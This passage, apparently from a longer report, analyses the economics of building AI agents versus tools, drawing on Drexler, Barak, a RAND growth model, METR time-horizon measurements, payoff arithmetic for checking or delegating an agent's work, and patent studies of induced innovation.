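Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most detailed reply to the view that competition leads to open-ended agents. Drexler observes that people value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. A company can build a separate system for each service, and when customers want something new, AI that helps with research and development can build that too. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. The development process as a whole has general ability, so no single agent needs it.

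Drexler applies this to medical research. Different systems could model cells, run experiments and compare research proposals, while people allocated the money and oversaw trials on patients, as the law often requires. He sees no clear technical advantage in giving one general agent the instruction to cure cancer.

Drexler's claim that agents offer "no compelling value" applies only to systems that modify themselves and pursue broad goals in the world. He counts stable agents with bounded tasks among the services that companies will sell, so an agent that does the month-end accounts is consistent with both his view and Gwern's. They disagree about whether competition will push firms beyond such bounded agents.

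Drexler answers the argument about speed by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. He agrees that competition will lead people to hand over missile defence, vehicle control and fast trading to AI, because a delay there can mean defeat. But a strategy may run for years, and its quality matters more than how quickly someone chose it. Spending an hour choosing a plan that lasts a year adds only about a hundredth of a percent to the total time. AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person several excellent options to choose from quickly in an emergency. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep authority over strategic decisions, because handing them over carries more risk and less benefit than handing over tactical ones.

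Drexler also doubts that each agent will do its own learning. A developer that pools experience from N agents gathers it N times as fast and spreads the cost of training over all of them. His example is Tesla, which was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware when he wrote and used their combined experience to improve the software. If the developer of 10,000 accounting agents promptly fixes each new kind of error, any one agent has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the first to make a given kind of error. General lessons go into the shared software, and each agent needs to remember only local facts, such as what a particular manager likes.

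The services view is weakest where the customer's goal is open-ended. Drexler acknowledges that people may build adaptive agents to make money, and he calls this a particularly difficult problem. Someone who wants to be richer may not care which steps get her there. If she buys market research, product design and advertising as separate services, she still has to coordinate them. Drexler replies that coordination can also be a service. But a service that chooses subgoals and directs other services for months is hard to distinguish from an open-ended agent, and Drexler says there is "no bright line" between the two. He also expects someone to build general agents eventually unless others prevent it, because many people want to build them whether or not it pays.

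### A shared model inside many agents

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) denies that tools and agents are rivals. He compares intelligence to physical strength. He is much weaker than a champion who can carry 300 kg for 24 metres, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. The strength belongs to the driver and machine together, and the machine has no plans of its own. Similarly, a model trained to predict text can supply intelligence to a person or to an AI agent.

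Barak's main argument is that developers use most of their computing to train models to predict existing text. This allows trillions of small corrections to a model, which would be impossible if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He therefore describes a stock-trading agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 as a predictor, which took 99.9% of the computing, plus a small amount of further training and instructions that make it act. He thinks agents have uses, but that most of their intellectual ability comes from the non-agentic model. Many agents with competing aims can use the same model, so it is less likely that one of them will dominate.

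The 99.9% figure dates from 2023. Developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning, so the predictor's share is probably lower now. Even at 99.9%, the predictor's share of computing doesn't measure its share of commercial value. The thin layer could determine whether a customer gets advice about her accounts or finished accounts, and she may pay far more for the latter. In reply to readers who cited Gwern, Barak wrote that he was not claiming that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. His argument is about how developers produce intelligence and doesn't refute Gwern's economic claim.

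Agents now on sale typically consist of a general model inside a software loop. The software sends the model a goal, a list of permitted actions and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns the next action, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or a limit on time or cost is reached.

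This design makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, because a chatbot can run on the same model. A reader replying to Barak pointed to AutoGPT, an early program of this kind, and argued that competition would push companies to make the change. Companies have since done so, as Gwern predicted. But a company can sell both, offering the chatbot to people who want advice and the agent to people who want the work done.

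The loop also gives the developer many of the controls that Drexler described, including a bounded task, a fixed list of permissions and a central model that the developer updates for everyone. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective, Drexler writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows mostly organise work on particular tasks. He is assessing his own forecast, and he omits one difference. In 2019 he expected developers to combine strongly differentiated systems, though not necessarily narrow ones, whereas many agents call one general model repeatedly for planning, writing and checking. Broad capability has turned out to be easier to achieve than he expected, which makes it easier to give an agent a broader job later. So far, the evidence supports Gwern's view that companies would build agents and Drexler's view that they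 would limit the agents' freedom.

### RAND's two worlds

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, the economist Sytsma (2025) tried to measure the economic stakes with a model he built at the research organisation RAND. The model compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace people in any job and help to multiply themselves.

Output in Tool World is

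Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α),

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. Agent World adds agents to the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ω × G))^(1−α).

G is the number of agents, and each agent does the work of ω human workers. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, which means that output would rise by 57% if agents did as much work as all the human workers together, with the same capital and technology.

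In the model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on computing hardware, which gets 15% cheaper each year, and each unit of hardware supports χ agents. More agents produce more output, which buys more hardware and so supports more agents. From a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, χ can also rise as hardware gets cheaper, to represent agents that help to copy themselves.

Technology improves through research. The yearly increase in A is

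λ × R × A^φ,

where R is research effort and λ is set so that productivity starts out growing at 0.9% a year. Sytsma starts φ at 0.45, which means that ideas get harder to find. By this equation, once technology has doubled, it takes about 46% more research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. If H_R is the number of human researchers and G_R is the number of agents doing research, then

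R = (1 + ψ_tool) × H_R in Tool World, and

R = H_R + ψ_agent × G_R in Agent World.

Here ψ_tool is the boost that a tool gives a researcher, and ψ_agent is the number of human researchers that one agent equals. Sytsma took the standard parts of the model from economic data, but had little to go on for the parts about AI. He grades the evidence himself:

| Quantity | Range | Sytsma's grade for the evidence |
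|---|---|---|
| Boost from a research tool (ψ_tool) | 10% to 90% | Weakly grounded |
| Share of output spent on computing | 0.3% to 10% | Weakly grounded |
| Workers equal to one agent (ω) | 1 to 10 | Highly speculative |
| Researchers equal to one agent (ψ_agent) | 1 to 20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of computing (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Highly speculative |
| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |

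He ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing random values from these and other ranges and starting both worlds from the same economy. Without AI, the economy grows by 1.8% a year on average. Tool World grows by 2.0% and Agent World by 5.8%, a mean gap of 3.8 percentage points; the median gap is 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's output is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's.

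A few extreme runs pull that last average up. Growth of 5.8% instead of 2.0% for 20 years would make an economy only about 2.1 times larger, and Agent World's median growth of 4.6% would make it about 1.7 times larger. But in some runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude ahead. The best predictor of the gap's size is χ, which Sytsma varied a thousandfold because he had no direct evidence for it.

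Tool World outperforms Agent World in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, agents are few and not much better than people. The research equations suggest a reason for the result. Agent World's equation has no ψ_tool, so its human researchers lose the help that tools would have given them, and a few mediocre agents may not make up for it. If, as Gwern argues, an agent can always serve as a tool, a firm would never face that loss.

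Sytsma also finds that growth accelerates sharply in runs where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, while a share below 25% brings only marginal gains. He suggests that partial adoption may therefore capture only a fraction of the benefits. But the runs with the most agents are also those in which agents happened to be cheap and productive, so comparing them with other runs does not show how much a given economy would gain by using more of the agents available to it.

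### Why Agent World wins

Sytsma calls the overall result "unsurprising" because the model defines Tool World as an economy limited by human population growth. Its workforce grows by 0.5% to 0.7% a year, while Agent World can buy as many workers as it can afford.

Other assumptions widen the gap. Tools in Sytsma's Tool World help researchers but do nothing directly for other workers, so an accountant with an excellent chatbot produces no more than one without it. The research boost also stays the same for 20 years, however cheap computing becomes. If a tool instead let every worker do the work of three, output under Sytsma's production equation would be the same as if each worker had been joined by two agents of human ability.

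Sytsma assumes that agents are never less productive than people, although he notes that existing systems may be. He also treats agents as perfect substitutes for people, which means an infinite σ, whereas published estimates of σ for AI research go down to about zero. He acknowledges that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if people and AI complemented each other, as some studies of existing AI suggest they do. He also assumes that developers have made agents safe and that the economy adjusts without disruption. He presents the two worlds as limits on what might happen and warns against reading them as forecasts.

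Even an accurate estimate of Agent World's extra output would not measure anyone's profit. Suppose agents add $100 billion to national output, but several developers sell near-identical ones and compete until the price just covers their costs. The developers then earn almost nothing extra, and their customers keep the gain. A tool that adds only $20 billion could be more profitable to sell if its sole supplier kept $5 billion of that. Gains from new ideas spread even more widely, because a discovery in Sytsma's model raises productivity everywhere at once.

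No firm in the model chooses between tools and agents. The share of output that goes to computing is drawn at random, whereas in Acemoglu's 2002 model, inventors' profits determine what they invent. Sytsma estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year would be worth about 60% of a year's output, which he sees as a strong incentive for rapid deployment. That incentive is strong for a government that cares about national income, but a developer would act on it only to the extent that it could charge for the gain.

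Sytsma calculates that Tool World would have to offer safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output to make up for the growth it forgoes by 2045, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Most of those benefits would go to the public, not to the developer.

### Agency without a lasting self-model

The agents in Sytsma's equations have no memory or identity. The model multiplies their number by their average productivity, so its results would be the same if each agent lasted an hour and passed its notes to a replacement. Gwern's agents need to know what they are unsure of to choose the next experiment, but this self-monitoring can end with the task. Gwern also lists long-term memory among the resources an agent can learn to use, but that memory need not describe the agent.

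Drexler's account gives developers a reason to do without individual self-models. If the developer collects every agent's errors and corrects the shared software, the developer, rather than each agent, keeps the lasting record of what the system does badly. In *The Resource Frame*, he adds that training rewards performance on tasks, not a system's own persistence. Barak's shared predictor can likewise serve thousands of agents with different names and aims.

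A persistent self-model could still be worth paying for, because an agent that decides which jobs to accept would benefit from knowing which ones it tends to fail. Some researchers also argue that robust agency needs a self, but the economic case for agents does not depend on that argument. Buyers have a reason to want an agent that keeps its own record of failures only if it outperforms an agent whose developer has already fixed those failures for every customer.

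## When handing over a whole task pays

For each job, a buyer can do the work herself, check an AI system's work before using it, or hand over the whole job and use the result unchecked. The best choice depends on how often the system succeeds, how much a success is worth, how much damage a failure does and how much checking costs.

### Three ways to get a report written

Let p be the chance that the agent completes the job correctly, V the value of a correct result and D the damage from a failure that nobody catches. Handing over the job earns, on average,

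pV − (1 − p)D.

Let C be the verification cost, meaning what the buyer spends on checking the work. If checking catches every failure, checked work earns

pV − C.

A failed job then earns nothing and does no damage. Both formulas leave out the agent's price, which is the same in either case.

Suppose a budget report takes 100 steps and a single wrong step spoils it. A correct report is worth $500, a wrong one that reaches management does $1,000 of damage, and a check costs $150. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability p that the report is correct is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, p is about 0.90. If the analyst writes the report herself, it is always correct but takes $300 of her time.

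| | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole report is right | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| She writes it herself | $200 | $200 |
| The agent writes it and she checks | $33 | $302 |
| She hands it over | −$451 | $357 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth turns handing over from the worst choice into the best. Handing over beats checking once the expected damage, (1 − p)D, is less than C, which in this example happens when p passes 85%, or about 99.84% per step. Checking beats doing the work herself once p passes 70%, or about 99.64% per step. Checking is therefore the best choice only within a narrow band of reliability per step, and a steadily improving agent could pass through it quickly. If she rewrites failed reports herself instead of discarding them, the band is wider, and checking is best when p is between 50% and 87.5%.

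Real checks also miss some failures. If the analyst catches only 80% of them, checked work at 99% reliability per step loses about $94. Some jobs aren't worth checking at any level of reliability, such as a list of possible slide titles, where a check costs $150 and a bad list does $50 of harm.

### When failures cluster

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of steps right in nine jobs out of ten, but only 90.9% in the tenth, where the accounts have an unusual layout. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent now completes about 81% of reports correctly instead of 37%. Handing over the whole task earns $221 instead of losing $451, although checking still earns slightly more, at $257.

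Tests of real agents show this kind of clustering. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Being able to tell these tasks apart can double a buyer's gain. Suppose prices are the same and the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Handing over every task unchecked loses the buyer an average of $250 per task, while checking every task earns her $100. If she can tell the tasks apart, she can hand over the first third unchecked, keep the agent away from the second and check its work on the mixed third. She then earns an average of $200 per task with the same agent.

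### METR's time horizons

METR measures how an agent's success rate changes with the length of the task. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the chance of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs in practice.

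Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests include few very long tasks, and that the time humans take on those is more often a guess.

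When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR published an update in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

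The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their current length, which a buyer needs to know when deciding whether to hand over a job today. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

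She also needs a success rate well above 50%, because at 50% handing over the budget report loses $250 on average. Without checks, an agent that succeeds half the time breaks even only if a failure costs no more than a success is worth. With checks, the work earns $100 at that rate, so the 50% horizon is a better guide to what people can supervise than to what they can delegate.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon sharply. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Extending the type of curve METR uses through those two points gives about 16 minutes at 85%, the threshold in the budget example, and about half a minute at 99%. These figures are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from 228 tasks and 26 AI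 systems, and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because they are self-contained and software can score the answers. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

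Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. The prices from the budget example give these payoffs:

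| Work at OpenAI | Success rate | Handed over | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on training runs | 79% | $185 | $245 |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% | −$310 | $80 |
| Complex inference coding | 25% | −$625 | −$25 |

Real values and damages would differ for each kind of work, but at these prices checking beats handing over in every row.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts scores on a broader capability index into METR's units and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. The comparison probably overstates the gap, since 26.7 hours is beyond the range METR considers reliable and OpenAI's staff may have given agents some impossible tasks. Even a gap a tenth as large would matter greatly to a buyer who based her rules for handing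 over tasks on the benchmark.

### When checking costs more than the work

Agents' success rates are rising, but the cost of checking them may not fall at the same pace. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model around this difference. They rank tasks by a number i, from 0 for the easiest to automate to 1 for the hardest. The cost of automating task i is

c_A = i/K,

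where K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. The cost of verifying it is

c_H = w × t/S,

where w is the checker's wage, S is the checker's experience and t is how long it takes for a mistake to show itself. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. In this model a slow result is expensive to verify even if the review itself is short, because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known.

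Firms automate a task when c_A is below w, and they can afford to check it when c_H is below a budget B. This gives four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

If w is 1 and K is 0.4, agents are cheaper than people for 40% of tasks. Doubling K raises that to 80% but leaves c_H unchanged, so some of the newly automated tasks may fall in the Runaway Risk Zone. Agents will therefore probably first take over work whose results people can judge in seconds. Catalini and colleagues point out that early AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code. Longer jobs that firms can still check come next. Beyond that point, firms have a reason to deploy agents without checking their work.

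The most a buyer should pay for a perfect check is (1 − p)D, which plays the role of B, counting only the damage that falls on her. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, but the analyst's firm bears only $100 of the $1,000 in damage, a share that depends partly on legal liability. Under the payoff formulas, handing over the whole task then earns the firm about $120, compared with $33 for checked work, even though everyone together still loses $451.

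Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to become more expensive. People learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer experienced checkers. In the model, if people get half as much practice and no training replaces it, S eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles at the same wage. More experienced checkers work faster, but if their wages rise faster than their speed, each check costs more. Checkers' corrections also become training data, which makes the next task cheaper to automate.

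Using one AI system to check another gives false confidence if the two share blind spots. Suppose a $10 automated check misses half of all failures. At 99% reliability per step, a buyer who believed the check caught every failure would expect to earn $173 per report but would actually lose $144.

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate their model from data, and its main result follows largely from including K in one cost but not the other. They acknowledge that better monitoring could shorten t and that practice in simulations could raise S. They also assume that unverified work adds nothing to useful output, but in the example above, a sufficiently reliable agent earns $357 per report when no one checks its work.

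The way developers train agents also keeps the two costs closer together than the model suggests. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Agents therefore tend to improve fastest at work that is easy to verify. The danger is greatest when an agent's work looks good long before anyone can know whether it is, as with a five-year company strategy.

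### The supervisor's own time

In Koren and colleagues' model, supervising AI takes up the worker's own time, so an AI system's capability is measured as its output per hour of supervision. A worker starts using the system when that output, weighted by how much her job needs it, is worth more than what she could produce herself in that hour.

A worker may spend most of her day on tasks other than the ones her job needs most. An analyst who is quick with spreadsheets but slow at slides may spend most of her time on spreadsheets but gain more from help with slides. In the model, an extra unit of a task is worth most when the job requires that task and the worker finds it hard.

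Adoption has two thresholds. Above the first, the worker uses AI for part of her time, and above the second she spends all of it supervising. Between them, partial use is the best choice and not a sign of reluctance. Some jobs never reach the second threshold. Suppose an analyst works eight hours a day, and her output is the square root of the product of two quantities, the hours' worth of analysis she produces and the hours she spends in meetings. Without AI she spends four hours on each and produces 4 units. If an AI system produces four hours' worth of analysis per hour of supervision, she spends four hours supervising and four in meetings, and produces 8. The system is four times as productive as she is at analysis, but her output only doubles because it can't attend the meetings.

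Small improvements near the first threshold can greatly widen the range of AI systems worth using. Koren and colleagues represent each mix of tasks as a direction and measure the angle between the system's mix and what the worker's job most needs. A system 2% above the minimum capability is worth using only if this angle is no more than about 11 degrees. At 8% above the minimum, the limit is about 22 degrees. This could explain why use of AI sometimes jumps after a modest upgrade.

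The model leaves out damage from failures, but it can be used with C set to the hours a check takes multiplied by the value of the analyst's hour. A two-hour check costs $150 if her hour is worth $75, and $300 at the end of the quarter, when her hour may be worth $150. The success rate above which handing over the task without a check beats checking then falls from 85% to 70%. The busiest people therefore have the strongest reason to skip the check, even if they are also the best qualified to do it.

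### Which properties the costs reward

An agent that monitors its own work and corrects nine in ten of its wrong steps raises its reliability per step from 99% to 99.9%. In the budget example, the most the buyer can earn from the agent then rises from $33 to $357 per report.

Self-monitoring can also reduce checking. Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of steps right and flags a fifth of its reports as doubtful, including nine in ten of the bad ones. If the analyst checks only the flagged reports, she earns about $413 per report, $56 more than by handing everything over. At 99% per step, the flags are nearly useless because most reports are wrong and the agent has to flag most of them. If it flags 60% and again catches nine in ten of the bad ones, she earns about $30 per report, slightly less than by checking everything.

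A lasting record of which jobs the agent fails is worth money too, because the buyer can use it to sort tasks, as in the GPT-5 example. The gain is the same whether the record is part of the agent's self-model or is kept by the developer, as in Drexler's account. Stable behaviour also helps, because the buyer can't estimate p well from past results if the developer keeps changing how the agent works.

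Memory about the user and the work lowers the cost of explaining the job, which the formulas leave out. If the analyst spends 40 minutes a month briefing the agent, at $75 an hour, that costs her $600 a year. Notes that cut the briefing to five minutes a month would save her $525. This matters most for small jobs, because a $50 briefing is a tenth of the value of a $500 report but the whole value of a $50 one. Memory may also raise p. METR compares the people whose times it uses as its human baseline to new hires with little context, and notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project.

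Open-ended goals raise both V and D. An agent told to keep the department within budget all year could be worth $5,000, but it could also do $10,000 of damage by cancelling the wrong contract. The job is also longer. If it takes 1,000 steps at 99.9% each, p falls back to about 0.37, and handing over the whole task loses nearly $4,500 on average. Ten separate stages of 100 steps, each worth $500 and each with a $150 check, would earn about $3,000. But to divide the work this way, the buyer must know the stages in advance, which is difficult when the agent chooses its own subgoals.

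Buyers can also reduce D directly by limiting what an agent may spend, delete or send. If such limits cut the damage from a bad budget report to $200, handing over the whole report at 99% reliability per step earns $56 instead of losing $451. That is better than checking, but worse than the $200 the analyst gains by writing the report herself. Such limits often cost less than a more reliable model, so firms have a reason to buy agents that do long jobs with narrow permissions.

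## What past technologies show

If profit steers invention, a change in what buyers need should change what inventors work on. Economists have tested this with records of patents and new products. The main difficulty is that good inventions create their own demand. A heart drug may sell well because research made it effective, so a link between sales and research doesn't show that the sales caused the research. The better studies look for changes in demand that inventors didn't cause, such as those produced by a war or a baby boom.

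### Drugs for an ageing population

Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used the ageing of the American baby boomers to measure how market size affects the number of new drugs. They calculated how the market for each type of drug would have changed over 30 years if its use at each age had stayed the same and only the size and income of each age group had changed. As the boomers grew older, fewer new drugs appeared in the categories used mostly by young people, and more appeared in those used mostly by the middle-aged. A 1% increase in the potential market led to roughly 4% more new drugs, excluding generics.

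That response looks implausibly large, but this may be because the paper measures potential customers instead of sales. Other data in the paper suggest that sales rise by about 4% when the potential market grows by 1%. The number of new drugs would then rise roughly in proportion to sales.

The paper's model also shows when demand has no effect. Let π be the yearly profit from owning the best drug of its type, a the number of discoveries per dollar of research, and r the interest rate. The yearly rate of new discoveries is

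a × π − r,

or zero if this is negative. Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year, a discovery takes $500 million of research on average, and the interest rate is 5%. The rate is then 0.15, or one new drug about every seven years. If the science were five times harder, a × π would fall to 0.04 and nobody would do the research, even though patients would pay as much as before.

Drug companies, like AI companies, can choose which needs to serve. But the study found that drug companies respond to changes in their markets 10 to 20 years in advance. They can do this because ageing is predictable, whereas demand for AI agents is much harder to predict.

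### Energy prices and the supply of ideas

The oil shocks of the 1970s provide a test closer to Hicks's original idea that inventors try to use less of whatever has become expensive. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) compared energy prices with American patents from 1970 to 1994. It measured each energy technology's share of all patent applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not affect the result.

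A later summary, *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003), gives the long-run elasticity as 0.354. If energy prices doubled permanently, energy patenting would eventually rise by about 28%, with more than half of the increase coming within five years. Some fields moved much faster. Inventors filed 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975.

Energy prices kept rising until 1981, but patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Later inventors cited newer energy patents less often, which suggests that the most useful ideas had come first. An early draft, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 1999), adds that technologies with poor research prospects showed no significant jump in patenting when prices rose. It also suggests that part of the first wave of patents consisted of existing ideas that high prices had made worth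 selling.

Demand for a technology can go unmet for a long time. According to the Progressive Economics Forum blog post *What Caused the American Civil War?* (2013), farmers began to mechanise the grain harvest by the mid-nineteenth century, but machines did not pick cotton until almost a century later. Inventors had tried, but cotton was about as hard to pick by machine as strawberries. Buyers might similarly want an agent that knows its own weaknesses long before anyone can build a good one. If few companies sell persistent self-models, there may be little demand for them, or they may be hard to make.

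Popp's work on power stations shows that inventors also respond to the specific costs buyers face. Before 1990, American rules required most new coal-fired plants to install equipment that removed 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Inventors made this equipment cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. A 1990 law then required plants to hold tradable permits for their emissions, so each extra ton removed was worth money. Patenting fell, but the equipment began to remove more sulphur.

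The same could happen with self-monitoring. If a customer's rules require only that an agent ask for approval before each payment, the developer gains more by making approval quick than by making the request show what might be wrong with the payment.

### Cotton machinery in the American Civil War

Hicks's idea concerns scarce inputs, but in the theory of directed technical change an abundant input can attract invention too. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014) tests this with the British cotton industry. In 1860 Britain bought 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The American Civil War then cut off much of the American supply, and the mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and harder to deseed.

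Inventors worked on those two problems. Hanlon compared patents for 22 types of machine used to prepare and spin cotton. Before the war, the three types that cleaned cotton or removed seeds accounted for 4% to 6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war and was back to 6% by 1867. One manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, went through four designs of seed-removing machine in four years. Hanlon estimates that the share of Indian cotton wasted in production fell by 19% to 30% between 1862 and 1868.

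Prices also changed as the theory predicts. Indian cotton first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when its relative supply grew. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, then stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874, even though Indian cotton was still relatively plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors mostly ignored these small sources, and their relative prices stayed low.

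In Acemoglu's model, an input that becomes more abundant returns exactly to its old relative price when the elasticity of substitution is 2. Hanlon cites an earlier estimate of 1.96 for Indian and American cotton, which would fit the price recovery well. But he thinks that estimate is too low, and his own estimates, which are above 5.5, are imprecise.

Computing power is in some ways like Indian cotton during the American Civil War, because its supply is growing quickly and its output often needs cleaning up. The analogy suggests that inventors will work on whatever makes cheap AI output usable, including self-monitoring and better ways to check results. But mill owners still wanted to make cloth. The war changed how inventors helped them do that, and it gave nobody a reason to build a machine that would choose another product.

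### Car engines and past work

A company's past inventions also affect what it invents next. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors with car patents from 1986 to 2005. They called patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles "clean" and those for combustion engines "dirty". Fuel prices vary between countries, largely because of taxes, and firms differ in how much they depend on each country. So they calculated a fuel price for each firm, averaged across countries and weighted by where the firm had patented before 1986.

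A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. By the study's estimates, a firm with twice the stock of dirty patents would file about 47% more dirty patents than an otherwise similar firm, and about 10% more clean ones. A firm with twice the stock of clean patents would file about 24% more clean patents and no more dirty ones. Firms also filed more clean patents when their inventors worked in countries where other firms had done clean research.

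These results support the idea that an early lead in agents could attract more work on agents. They also suggest that the lead may not last. Doubling a firm's stock of dirty patents less than doubled the number of new ones it produced, so its advantage would shrink over time unless something else sustained it. High fuel prices could also redirect firms that had specialised in combustion engines.

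The engine figures can't be used as values for AI, because an agent and a chatbot may run on the same model, while a combustion engine and an electric motor share few parts. A company that has spent years on chatbots can therefore reuse more of its work when it turns to agents than an engine maker can when it turns to batteries.

### Wages and machines that replace workers

The study closest to the choice between agents and tools concerns automation. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) searched the text of European machinery patents for words such as "robot" and "numerical control". They used the results to identify technical categories where automation was common, then counted patents in those categories worldwide. Their sample covers 3,236 firms from 1997 to 2011.

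Machine makers respond to the wages their customers pay, often in other countries. One study found that when low-skill wages rose by 1%, machine makers filed 2% to 5% more automation patents. The number of patents they filed for other improvements to machinery did not change. After Germany's Hartz labour reforms of 2003 to 2005, which economists credit with lowering labour costs, foreign firms that depended more on the German market filed fewer automation patents.

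Higher wages for skilled workers had the opposite effect and reduced automation patents by a similar amount. The likely reason is that skilled workers run and maintain the machines, so a factory that pays them more gains less from automating. AI is aimed largely at skilled office work. Higher pay for analysts, for example, should encourage the invention of agents if agents replace analysts, but could discourage it if agents need analysts to supervise them. According to a press release distributed by idw, a German science news service, the researchers want further study of how high-skill wages affect recent automation such as AI.

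An ageing workforce has a similar effect to higher wages. Hémous and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found more patents for robots and numerical control in countries whose populations were ageing faster. The study compared countries rather than individual firms, so it is harder to rule out that other differences between countries explain the result.

Together, the patent studies are strong evidence that demand changes the direction of invention. Their estimates of how much differ, partly because each study measures a different kind of demand. The studies also don't separate machines that repeat one motion from machines that plan their own work, because both count as automation. The histories of particular products give more evidence of how much freedom buyers wanted machines to have.

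### Machine tools

| Technology | Who paid first | What buyers handed over | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerically controlled machine tools | The US Air Force | Cutting a part | The design and the program |
| Aircraft automation | Armed forces and airlines | Most of the flying | The destination and final authority |
| Algorithmic trading | Trading firms and funds | Price, size and timing of trades | The strategy and risk limits |
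| Driverless taxis | Investors | The whole drive | The destination and service area |

A machinist at an ordinary milling machine reads a drawing and guides the cutting tool by hand. Numerical control replaced these movements with coded instructions, at first on punched tape. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves and paid to develop the technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Few manufacturers wanted to buy one, so the Air Force paid for more than 100 and placed them with its contractors.

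The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers also wanted control over their workers. In record-playback, an alternative to numerical control, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. Both methods automated the cutting, but record-playback let the machinist decide how to make the part, while numerical control gave that decision to programmers in an office. Noble thought this explained much of managers' preference for numerical control, even though it was expensive and often unreliable.

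Record-playback also could not easily produce the shapes the Air Force needed, which were too complicated for a person to cut. This technical limit explains the Air Force's choice better than it explains the choices of firms making simpler parts, so Noble may still be right about those firms.

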